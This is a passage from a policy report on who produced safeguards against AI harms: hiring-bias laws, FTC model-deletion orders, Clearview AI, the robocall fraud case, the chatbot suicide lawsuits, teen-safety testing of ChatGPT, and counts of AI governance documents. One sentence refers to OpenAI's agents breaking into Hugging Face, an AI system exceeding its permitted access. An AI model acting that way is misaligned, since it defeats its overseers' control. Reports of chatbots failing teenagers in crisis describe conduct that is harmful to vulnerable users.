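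Fines can reach $1,500 a day for each violation (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but the city has rarely looked for violations. New York's state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years.

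*Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) describes Stanford research which found that a hiring tool can pass an audit overall and still systematically screen out Black applicants. This could happen if a tool advanced 60 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants at one employer, and the reverse at another. The ratio of the Black selection rate to the white selection rate would be 1 for the two employers combined, but 0.5 at the first.

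The Illinois legislature passed HB 3773, which amended the state's Human Rights Act to ban employers from using AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group. Employers must also tell people when they use AI in hiring. The law has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to the AI Law Tracker. Because these rules are part of the Human Rights Act, applicants can complain to the state's human rights agency and then sue.

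California's Civil Rights Council, part of the state's civil rights agency, used a decades-old employment law to write regulations that took effect on October 1, 2025. A vendor that screens applicants for an employer can now count as its agent, much as in Lin's ruling. Employers must keep data from automated hiring systems for four years, which should help with evidence problems like those the Workday plaintiffs have faced. A court can also consider whether and how well an employer tested its system for bias.

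Colorado tried to go furthest with its 2024 AI Act, which would have required companies to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, including hiring. Legislators delayed the start from February to June 2026. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). On May 14, before the original law took effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

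Colorado's replacement law mainly requires disclosure. From January 1, 2027, a company must tell people when it uses covered technology to influence an important decision. After a bad outcome, it must explain the technology's role and let the person ask to correct inaccurate data. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) points out that the law covers software that only guides or assists a human decision. California's privacy rules, which start the same day, cover only systems that decide without meaningful human involvement. A tool that ranks applicants for a recruiter could therefore fall under Colorado's law but not California's rules.

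Rejected applicants cannot sue under the Colorado law, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Colorado Legislature Repeals and Replaces Colorado AI Act* (2026), so enforcement depends on the state attorney general. The attorney general's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), Crenshaw objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding, and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. The objection is fair, but the office's discretion also leaves applicants unsure whether anyone will enforce the law.

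Connecticut added a narrower rule, SB 5, in October 2026. Mills reports that it bars employers from citing their use of AI as a defense against a discrimination claim. That defense would probably have failed in most courts even without the rule.

These measures weaken the common claim that the safeguards came from lawsuits and existing regulators. Local Law 144 and HB 3773 are new laws passed by lawmakers. Only California's regulations clearly came from an established regulator. Lawsuits changed Facebook's job ads and iTutorGroup's hiring policy, but they have not yet produced a safeguard that covers most AI hiring tools.

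The claim is more accurate about where the legal standard came from. Illinois and California extended existing civil rights laws, and auditors in New York City use a version of a calculation from 1978. The two laws that departed most from existing discrimination law, New York City's and Colorado's, have so far been the weakest in practice.

### Who filled the gap after the federal retreat?

The federal government did much less after January 2025. That month, the EEOC, which had sued iTutorGroup, removed its AI guidance from its website, including a 2023 document that applied the four-fifths rule to hiring algorithms. In April, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement the lowest priority. The EEOC then gave its staff until the end of September to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact.

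The president could not repeal Title VII, which still prohibits disparate impact. Private plaintiffs can still sue, but they have to pay for the lawyers and experts that the EEOC might have provided. Losing that help matters more in AI cases than in most other discrimination cases, because a biased model rarely leaves evidence of intent.

In the Workday case, others took over part of the EEOC's role. The agency filed a brief supporting Mobley in 2024 but later stopped pursuing such cases. In February 2026, the charitable arm of AARP, a group for older Americans, backed the plaintiffs' argument that the age law covers job applicants. Lin agreed a few weeks later, partly because she found the EEOC's longstanding interpretation persuasive.

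States also became more important, though mostly not in response to the federal retreat. Illinois and Colorado passed their laws in 2024, the same year California proposed its regulations. In December 2025, after the retreat, New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted disparate-impact rules that cover automated hiring tools. Colorado, however, weakened its law. Applicants' protection now depends more on where they live, unless courts elsewhere follow Lin and apply the law of the state where a vendor is based.

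### Did vendors audit their tools before anyone made them?

Some vendors tested for bias before any law required an AI audit. Raghavan, Barocas, Kleinberg and colleagues reviewed the public claims of 18 vendors in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2020). Several of the vendors tested or adjusted their models with the four-fifths rule in mind, before Local Law 144 existed and before Mobley sued.

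The vendors ran these audits before there was specific legal pressure to do so, but they were selling to employers who had long been open to disparate-impact suits. The audits therefore don't clearly count against the claim as voluntary action. The vendors' choice of test also suggests that they had the law in mind. A company worried only about fairness might have measured something else, such as whether its scores predicted job performance equally well for every group.

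Workday's testing gives more direct evidence. The company says publicly that it rigorously tests its products as part of a "Responsible AI program". In court, it kept the results from the plaintiffs by arguing that its lawyers had selected the data and that the tests were done to get legal advice. The magistrate judge agreed in May 2026 (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). According to Favro's *AI Governance*, only people who needed the data for legal advice could see it. Workday had an incentive to describe its tests this way, since tests done for business reasons would have been harder to keep secret. Still, if its account is accurate, Workday ran these tests mainly out of concern about legal liability.

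The ruling also gives other companies a reason to test in secret. Maatman and his co-authors, who work at a law firm, advise companies to run bias tests under their lawyers' direction. A vendor can then find and fix a problem without giving plaintiffs evidence, which may encourage more honest testing. But applicants and regulators cannot check whether it fixed anything. California's regulations encourage disclosure instead, because an employer that wants credit for its testing will probably have to show the results to the court.

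## Who produced safeguards for privacy, against fraud, and for children?

When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first acted against AI models built from personal data, the United States had no general privacy law comparable to its laws on hiring. The agency relied mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, a decades-old ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which let it treat a company's broken promise about people's data as deception.

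### Orders to delete AI models

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. It told users that it would not apply facial recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, but for most users the feature was on by default. The company also used faces from users' photos to develop technology that it sold to other businesses, and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts.

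In a settlement the FTC announced in January 2021, Everalbum agreed to delete those photos, the facial data it had taken without consent, and any models it had developed with users' photos. Lawyers call the forced deletion of models algorithmic disgorgement. Deleting only the photos would have let Everalbum keep most of what it had gained, because a trained model retains what it learned after its training data is erased. The company paid no fine, because the FTC usually cannot seek one for a first violation of Section 5.

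In 2019 the FTC ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete algorithms, but the company was already bankrupt. In March 2022 the agency used the same remedy against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. WW had allegedly collected data from children under 13 without their parents' permission, which a 1998 children's privacy law forbids. That law allows penalties, so WW paid $1.5 million and deleted the data and any algorithms derived from it.

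The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters from 2012 to 2020. According to the FTC's complaint, the system often matched innocent customers to people on a watchlist, and staff followed them, searched them or told them to leave. False matches were more common in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighborhoods. In December 2023 Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security and to delete the images and the models built from them. It disputed the allegations and said it had only tested the technology in a limited number of stores.

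In all these cases an established regulator used an old law, which fits the common claim. But the orders had less direct effect than their terms suggest. Everalbum had shut down its app before settling. Rite Aid had stopped using facial recognition three years before its order, and it closed its last stores in 2025. The orders probably had more effect as warnings to other companies, though that is hard to measure.

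### The Illinois biometric law and Clearview AI

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008. The act requires companies to get written consent before collecting a fingerprint or face scan, and lets people sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that people can sue without showing any injury beyond the violation itself. This removed an obstacle that stops many privacy lawsuits, since people can rarely prove that a scan of their face harmed them.

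Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a case under Illinois's biometric privacy law over software that suggested names for people in photos. A judge approved the settlement in February 2021, and that November Facebook announced that it would shut down the system and delete more than a billion people's face data. The settlement did not require a worldwide shutdown, so Facebook chose to make that change itself, though under heavy legal pressure. Texas later used its own 2009 biometric law to win $1.4 billion from Facebook's parent company, Meta, over the same feature.

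Clearview AI collected billions of photos from websites without asking anyone, and built a search engine that can identify a stranger from a picture. The American Civil Liberties Union sued under the Illinois law in 2020. In a May 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed never to give most private companies and individuals in the United States access to its database. It also agreed not to sell access to Illinois police for five years. Police elsewhere could keep using it, and Clearview did not have to delete the database.

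A separate class action ended in March 2025, when a federal judge approved a settlement that gave the victims 23% of Clearview, a stake then worth about $52 million. Clearview could not afford a large cash payment. More than 20 state attorneys general objected, partly because the deal did not stop the company from collecting faces. The victims would also get more money if Clearview became more valuable.

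### Which European fines survived?

European data protection authorities have used the General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, against several AI companies. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 and ordered it to stop collecting data about people in their countries. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not shown that it had complied. The Netherlands fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024, and the Dutch authority said the company could not appeal because it had not objected in time.

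Britain's data protection regulator fined Clearview about £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine in October 2023, reasoning that British data law did not cover a company that served only foreign police and security agencies. Two years later a higher tribunal disagreed and sent the case back. Fines upheld on appeal must still be collected, and Clearview has no office in the European Union and denies that EU data law applies to it. These orders are legally compulsory, but they have limited Clearview much less than the Illinois settlement, which the company signed and an American court can enforce.

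Italy had more influence over OpenAI. In March 2023 its data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT, citing the lack of age checks and of a legal basis for training on personal data. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding an age question, clearer privacy notices and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The block was more effective than the fine, because OpenAI had made the changes long before it was fined.

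The Italian authority also acted against Replika, an AI companion app. In February 2023 it blocked the app from using Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people, and in 2025 it fined the developer €5 million. It found the app's age checks were still inadequate two years after the block.

### An old telephone law and a fake president

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, urging them not to vote. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid someone to make the recording with AI.

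The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone networks, responded on February 8 by ruling that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. That law restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent. The ruling required no new legislation and took effect at once. People who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law on purpose.

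The FCC fined Kramer $6 million that September, but for a different violation, disguising the number the calls came from. A 2009 law forbids this if the caller means to defraud or cause harm, so the case would have been much the same if an impressionist had recorded the message. Kramer said he would not pay, and a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2025. Lingo Telecom, the company that carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million and to check its customers and their numbers more carefully. This agreement is probably the more useful result, because a phone company can stop calls from many criminals.

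The FCC's ruling on AI voices also became weaker in June 2025, when the Supreme Court decided that federal trial courts do not have to accept the agency's reading of the 1991 law in private lawsuits. A judge could still agree with the FCC that a cloned voice is artificial, and the wording of the law supports that view.

### The FTC's fraud cases

The FTC's rule against impersonating governments and businesses took effect in April 2024. Impersonation was already illegal, but in 2021 the Supreme Court had taken away the agency's main way of recovering victims' money in court. The new rule lets the agency seek refunds and civil penalties from violators. Because the rule covers only impersonation of governments and businesses, it applies to a scammer who pretends to be a bank, with or without AI, but not to one who clones a grandson's voice. The FTC proposed extending the rule to impersonation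 of individuals in 2024, citing AI as a reason, but the proposal does not count as a safeguard.

In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. Four of them protected people from false claims about AI, rather than from fraud committed using AI. Three of these concerned business schemes that allegedly used false promises about AI to take customers' money. The fourth was against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its service was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence.

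Only the fifth case, against a writing service called Rytr, was about what an AI tool could produce. The FTC alleged that Rytr could generate detailed customer reviews unrelated to any real experience, and its order banned the company from offering a review-writing service. In December 2025, under new leadership, the agency set the order aside, concluding that the complaint had not shown a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

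### What did companies do about fraud, and did losses fall?

AI developers and platforms took some measures against fraud before anyone ordered them to. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that it could clone a voice from a 15-second recording, but gave access only to a small group of partners because of the risk of misuse. ElevenLabs, whose software had reportedly produced the fake Biden recording, suspended the account responsible. Google added a feature to some Android phones that listens for signs of a scam during a call and warns the user.

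Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products in March 2025 and found that four had no meaningful technical check on whether the speaker had agreed to the cloning.

Even when a scam call gets through, a bank can still stop the payment. American law generally requires banks to refund a transfer that a thief made from a customer's account, but not one that the customer was tricked into making. In October 2024, Britain's payments regulator went further and began requiring banks to refund most customers who are tricked, up to £85,000. That requirement gives banks a reason to question suspicious payments, whether or not AI was involved.

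There seems to be no good estimate of how much any of these measures reduced losses from AI-enabled fraud. Americans reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud of all kinds in 2024, 25% more than the year before, according to the FTC. In Britain, losses from payments that victims were tricked into making rose 12% in the first half of 2025 from a year earlier, according to the trade body UK Finance, although victims got more of the money back. Losses might have risen faster without the new rules, and victims often cannot tell whether a voice or message came from AI.

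The claim is roughly right about who acted against fraud, since the FCC and the FTC took most of the action, using powers they already had. There is little evidence that their actions reduced AI-enabled fraud.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app where people talk with AI characters, many made by other users. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. Her main allegations were that the company failed to prevent an inappropriate relationship between the boy and a chatbot, and failed to respond adequately when he wrote about harming himself (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*).

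On May 21, 2025, a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed. Product liability law normally covers physical goods, and courts do not usually treat ideas or words as products. The judge ruled that Garcia could sue over defects in the app's design, such as the lack of age checks, but not over the ideas expressed in it. The judge also found that Character.AI could owe a duty of care because it had released a product that created a foreseeable risk. Google remained a defendant because it had allegedly helped build the underlying model. The judge was "not prepared" to decide at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment.

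In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Goldman criticizes nearly every part of the ruling. He argues that no one can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app expresses, so the judge's distinction would fail. He also argues that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment prohibits the government from requiring them. The first objection is serious, particularly for a chatbot, whose main feature is what it writes. The second weakened a month later, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography websites, though that decision does not settle the question for chatbots.

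No higher court will resolve these disputes in Garcia's case because the parties agreed to settle, as a filing on January 7, 2026, showed. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and Duffy reported that the terms were not immediately available. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). If the settlement requires changes to the product, the public cannot check them.

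### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company valued continued use over the boy's safety. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused his death and says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

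More families and individuals sued, and on February 3, 2026, a judge combined the Raine case with 11 others for joint management. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) also paused all of them until the courts assigned a judge to manage the group. Adam's father had opposed the move, and OpenAI had supported it. Joint management spares the courts from deciding the same questions a dozen times, but the oldest case has to wait for newer ones.

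In July, lawyers told the new judge, Ethan Schulman, that the group of about two dozen cases could grow to 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August he approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By December 1 the group had grown to 33 cases, and a central question was still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). If it is a service, the families cannot use product liability law and would have to rely on theories such as negligence, which are harder to prove.

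### Suits, laws and product changes in order

California legislators also responded with SB 243, which applies to companion chatbots, which simulate a social relationship. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also take steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. At least every three hours, they must remind the minor to take a break and repeat that the chatbot is not human. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

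The federal Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including images made with AI. It protects adults as well as children. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the FTC can act against platforms that don't comply.

| Date | Suit, inquiry or law | Product change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI and Google | Character.AI announces limits on sexual conversations with minors, on the same day |
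| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers, three days later |
| May 2025 | President Trump signs the Take It Down Act; a judge lets most of Garcia's case proceed | |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI says it will introduce parental controls, on the same day |
| September 2025 | The FTC orders seven companies to answer questions about chatbots and children; Garcia and Adam Raine's father testify in the Senate | OpenAI introduces parental controls |
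| October 2025 | Governor Newsom signs SB 243 | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s |
| November 2025 | | Character.AI's ban takes effect |
| January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect; Character.AI and Google agree to settle five cases | OpenAI says it will use age prediction to place minors in an under-18 version |
| May 2026 | Platforms' duty to remove intimate images takes effect | |
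| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | |
| August 2026 | | OpenAI announces ChatGPT for Teens |
| October 2026 | Eight more states sue OpenAI | |

Character.AI banned minors from chatting without a court order. The ban took effect six weeks before the settlement filing, and no judge had ruled on what the app must do. SB 243 cannot fully explain the ban, since the law allows minors to use companion chatbots. Florida's suit came too late to explain anything before June 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes that suit as resting on concerns similar to those in the eight later suits, which mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety. None of the nine suits had produced a safeguard by early December.

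The lawsuits did not necessarily cause the changes that followed them. A company is unlikely to design new limits for minors in one day, so Character.AI had probably been working on its first changes before Garcia sued. It may have expected the suit, or planned the changes anyway and announced them when publicity was worst. The same applies to OpenAI's promise of parental controls.

There is better evidence about Character.AI's 2025 ban. The company attributed it to feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. Some of those regulators became involved because of Garcia. Illinois and several other states began investigating the company after that lawsuit, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The suit therefore probably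 contributed to the ban through these investigations as well as the threat of damages. How much each mattered is still unclear, and a company under investigation has an interest in saying that it listens to regulators.

Bad publicity can also lead a company to add safeguards without a family's lawsuit. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Within about two weeks, Meta said it was training the chatbots not to, although a senator had opened an inquiry by then.

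By this report's rule, Character.AI and OpenAI produced these product changes, though the report also notes the pressure on them. Legislators produced SB 243 and the Take It Down Act. The common claim is therefore weaker for children than for privacy if "came from lawsuits" means a court ordered the safeguard. It is much stronger if the phrase means lawsuits pushed companies to act, but then political pressure should also count when companies write policies on catastrophic risk.

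### Do the new protections work?

Character.AI made the most drastic change. According to Fortune (2025), it first limited under-18s to two hours of chat a day, then ended their open-ended chats by November 25, 2025, and offered them tools for making videos and stories instead. It also introduced a system for estimating users' ages. Without this system, a teenager could avoid the ban by entering a false date of birth.

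OpenAI chose to keep teenagers as users and change what ChatGPT offers them. On August 18, 2026, it announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features it turns on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17. The features include filters for sensitive content, reminders to take breaks and a study mode that gives hints instead of answers. Parents who link their account to their child's can set quiet hours and receive alerts in some dangerous situations.

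Common Sense Media, a group that advises parents about technology, tested ChatGPT that summer and again after the launch, using more than 4,000 prompts in total. On October 7 it rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, by the group's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, found that the chatbot refused explicit sexual role-play but failed to direct users to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where it should have.

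Testers also discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, but the parent received no alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive subjects. Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version over many days of testing, even after the user said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

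OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have happened before the parental controls were fully active, which would make the findings inaccurate, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Such a delay could explain why new accounts produced no alerts and older ones did. It would not explain the missed crisis referrals or the failure to recognize a self-declared 13-year-old, because neither depends on a parent's settings. The institute says it confirmed that its accounts were in the teen version before repeating the tests. Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies it evaluates, so any financial bias it has is probably not against OpenAI.

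Even a protection that works may not last if a company adopted it by choice. Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Two days later, 40 attorneys general warned the court that the limits on minors were incomplete and voluntary, and that a buyer could reverse them.

Character.AI planned to sell its users' private conversations. The records came from more than 21 million American accounts, at least 2.1 million registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Garcia (2025) had warned senators a year earlier that chatbots' memory "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". In November, Oregon's attorney general secured a court-appointed monitor to review the sale, according to Nguyen's *Keeping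 Kids Safe* (2026). A coalition of 42 attorneys general still opposed the sale on November 24, a week before the planned auction, because it included no safeguards for the people whose conversations were being sold.

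## What do the counts show, and where do dual-purpose safeguards belong?

A few hand-picked cases can make almost any pattern look convincing, so several research groups have counted AI policies instead. Their totals are useful, but none measures exactly what the common claim is about.

### What 684 federal documents mention

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 684 US federal documents about AI, including bills, laws, executive orders and agency guidance. Each document's last major activity, such as a proposal or enactment, took place between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. The documents come from AGORA, an archive run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

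The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored every document on 24 kinds of risk. A document got the lowest score if it did not mention a risk, and the middle score if it mentioned the risk in no more than a few sentences without describing specific measures. The top score, "good coverage", required explicit measures with clear procedures, usually at least a paragraph. For example, a bill that warned about cloned voices would also have to tell companies what to do about them to get the top score for fraud.

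| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of 684 | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy violations | 184 | 27% | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 160 | 23% | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 |
| Discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 |

The rows overlap because one document can mention several risks, and because "dangerous capabilities" includes skill at hacking and weapons development. Harm to children has no category of its own. The closest is probably exposure to toxic content, which includes child sexual abuse material and appears in 38 documents.

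Federal drafters addressed catastrophic risk. They mentioned cyberattacks and weapons more often than discrimination, and they covered these threats well in as many documents as they covered privacy well. They gave much less attention to loss of control, but the count ends several months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The scoring is only moderately reliable. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes the pilot for the wider project, which compared five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project, has warned on its *AI Governance Map* that the model does not apply the category "governance failure" well enough for its high total to be reliable. The categories in the table are more concrete, so the model may have scored them better, but small differences between rows probably mean little.

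### Why this count cannot settle the claim

A bill that died in committee counts as much in the totals as a major executive order, and many of the documents never became law. Across the whole AGORA archive, the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that 43% of the documents written as binding law had been enacted, 46% were defunct, and the rest were still proposals.

AGORA also usually leaves out general laws that do not mention AI. This excludes the Civil Rights Act, the FTC Act and the 1991 telephone law. According to the claim, laws like these provide safeguards against present harms. For example, experts surveyed for a related project rated finance extremely vulnerable to AI-enabled fraud, yet only 20% of the federal documents that mention fraud also mention finance. Hung and colleagues point out that finance is already heavily regulated under general laws, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

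The count includes only federal documents, so it also omits company frameworks and state laws such as SB 53, whose producers the claim credits with safeguards against catastrophic risk. It can show what federal officials and legislators wrote about, but not who produced most of the safeguards.

### How many of these measures became law?

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* (Narayanan and Rathinam, 2025) covers 147 documents, all from laws that Congress passed between January 2020 and March 2025. Most were parts of annual defense bills. A single section of a bill often counts as a separate document in AGORA, so one long defense bill can add many entries to the total.

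Most of these measures commissioned studies, funded research or training, or brought officials and companies together. One authorized grants for teaching subjects including AI to high school students in a military training program. Another required the National Security Agency to set up an AI security center. Very few placed concrete requirements on AI systems, so hardly any would count as safeguards against catastrophic risks or present harms. The count excludes later measures, such as the Take It Down Act.

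The states passed far more rules. According to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, state legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 144. Of the new laws, 67 dealt with deepfakes, 22 put duties only on public bodies, and 27 contained no mandates at all. The remaining 28 put specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI. Only two of the 144, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, were frontier AI laws.

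The pattern continued in 2026. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counted 109 new state AI laws by July 1, including 14 on companion chatbots and at least six on health insurers' use of AI. Six of the chatbot laws came from states under full Democratic control and eight from states under full Republican control. The only new frontier bill close to passing at that point was in Illinois. Connecticut adopted only one part of the California and New York model, whistleblower protection for employees of frontier developers.

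These totals depend heavily on what each group includes. Brennen counted 159 state AI laws for 2025, while MultiState counted 144. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* lists 27 state laws from 2023 to 2025 that affect private developers and users of AI, but MultiState found 28 such laws for 2025 alone. The forum also says New York's frontier statute takes effect on January 1, 2027, so that law is not yet a safeguard by the definition used here.

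All three counts support the claim that there are only "a few new statutes" on catastrophic risk. They weaken the claim that safeguards against present harms came mainly from lawsuits and existing regulators, since legislators would then have had less reason to pass dozens of new laws on deepfakes and chatbots. But the number of laws is a poor guide to their effect. New York City's hiring law is rarely enforced, and many deepfake laws punish the person who makes a fake without restricting the company whose tool was used.

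### What companies prohibited and what they promised

Researchers can also count company policies, but the result depends on which documents they read. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compares eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China with 16 policies from nine AI developers. The team read every line by hand and sorted the risks they found into 314 categories. The company documents were acceptable use policies, which tell customers what they may not do with a model.

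The researchers grouped these documents into 13 sets. Every set prohibited privacy violations, and 12 prohibited child sexual abuse content. Only six explicitly discussed AI operating unsafely without human control. Together, the companies named more kinds of risk than the governments did. The researchers found mandatory requirements in the EU AI Act for only seven of their 45 mid-level risk categories.

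The researchers deliberately left out frontier safety policies, which have nearly the opposite emphasis. Of the 12 that METR compared, 11 cover chemical or biological weapons, but only two mention discrimination or harm to children. So developers did write rules about present harms, but mostly in documents that restrict their customers rather than themselves.

An acceptable use policy becomes a safeguard only when the company enforces it, for example with filters or account bans, which it usually can't do for an open model. Only one of the 13 sets of policies, from the image-generation company Stability AI, specifically prohibited nonconsensual nudity, although broader bans on sexual content in the others may have covered some of the same images. States passed many of their deepfake laws in the following year.

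Franklin (2026) did include frontier policies among the 21 prominent laws, frameworks and declarations scored in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*. Each was scored on 29 kinds of risk, from 0 for no mention to 3 for specific provisions with enforcement. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy averaged 2.3 on both alignment and control and security and conflict, while the EU AI Act averaged 1.3 and 0.5 respectively. No company policy scored a 3 on any risk, because none had outside enforcement.

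Franklin's scores support the part of the claim about catastrophic risk, since the most detailed rules were voluntary. But the scores are one person's judgments about documents chosen for their prominence, and they provide little evidence about present harms because the list contained no lawsuits or old civil rights laws.

### Can one safeguard belong to both categories?

All these counts sort measures by their stated risk, but a dual-purpose safeguard reduces both a catastrophic risk and a present harm. Misuse monitoring is the clearest example, because the same team at an AI company can find and ban both spies and scammers.

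Testing before release, often called red-teaming, can also serve both purposes. Testers who try to get instructions for a weapon out of a model can use many of the same tricks to see whether it will encourage self-harm. However, a company's frontier policy might require stronger protections if the model gives weapon instructions but not if it encourages self-harm.

Incident reporting and whistleblower protection could be just as broad, but SB 53 ties both to catastrophic risk, so they would not normally apply to a chatbot that harms teenagers.

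Identity checks use a similar technique for different purposes. A DNA supplier checks whether a customer is a legitimate scientist, a phone company checks who is behind a batch of calls, and Character.AI estimates whether a user is an adult. A system built for one of these purposes would not work for the others.

The same is true of content provenance, which means marking material to show where it came from. California required AI providers to put an invisible watermark in AI-generated output from August 2026, according to *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws*. That may help people recognize a fake video. Google DeepMind's experimental mark for AI-designed proteins applies a similar idea to the risk of biological weapons, but neither mark helps with the other problem.

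### Recoding twelve safeguards

The table below sorts twelve safeguards by their stated purpose and by their main effect so far. This illustrative sample covers all seven harms and the six kinds of safeguard just described, but it is not random, and a different selection would give different totals.

| Safeguard | Producer | Stated purpose | Main effect so far | Reduces both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
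| Filters on biological requests | Anthropic | Catastrophic | Catastrophic | No |
| Bans on accounts that misuse models | AI companies | Catastrophic | Present | Yes |
| Testing before release | AI companies | Catastrophic | Catastrophic | Yes |
| Limited access to Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Catastrophic | Present | Yes |
| SB 53 incident reports | California | Catastrophic | Catastrophic | No |
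| SB 53 whistleblower protection | California | Catastrophic | Catastrophic | No |
| Customer checks by DNA suppliers | White House | Catastrophic | Catastrophic | No |
| Customer checks by Lingo Telecom | FCC | Present | Present | No |
| Deletion of Everalbum's models | FTC | Present | Present | No |
| iTutorGroup consent decree | EEOC and a court | Present | Present | No |
| End of open-ended chats for minors | Character.AI | Present | Present | No |
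| Watermarks on AI output | California | Present | Present | No |

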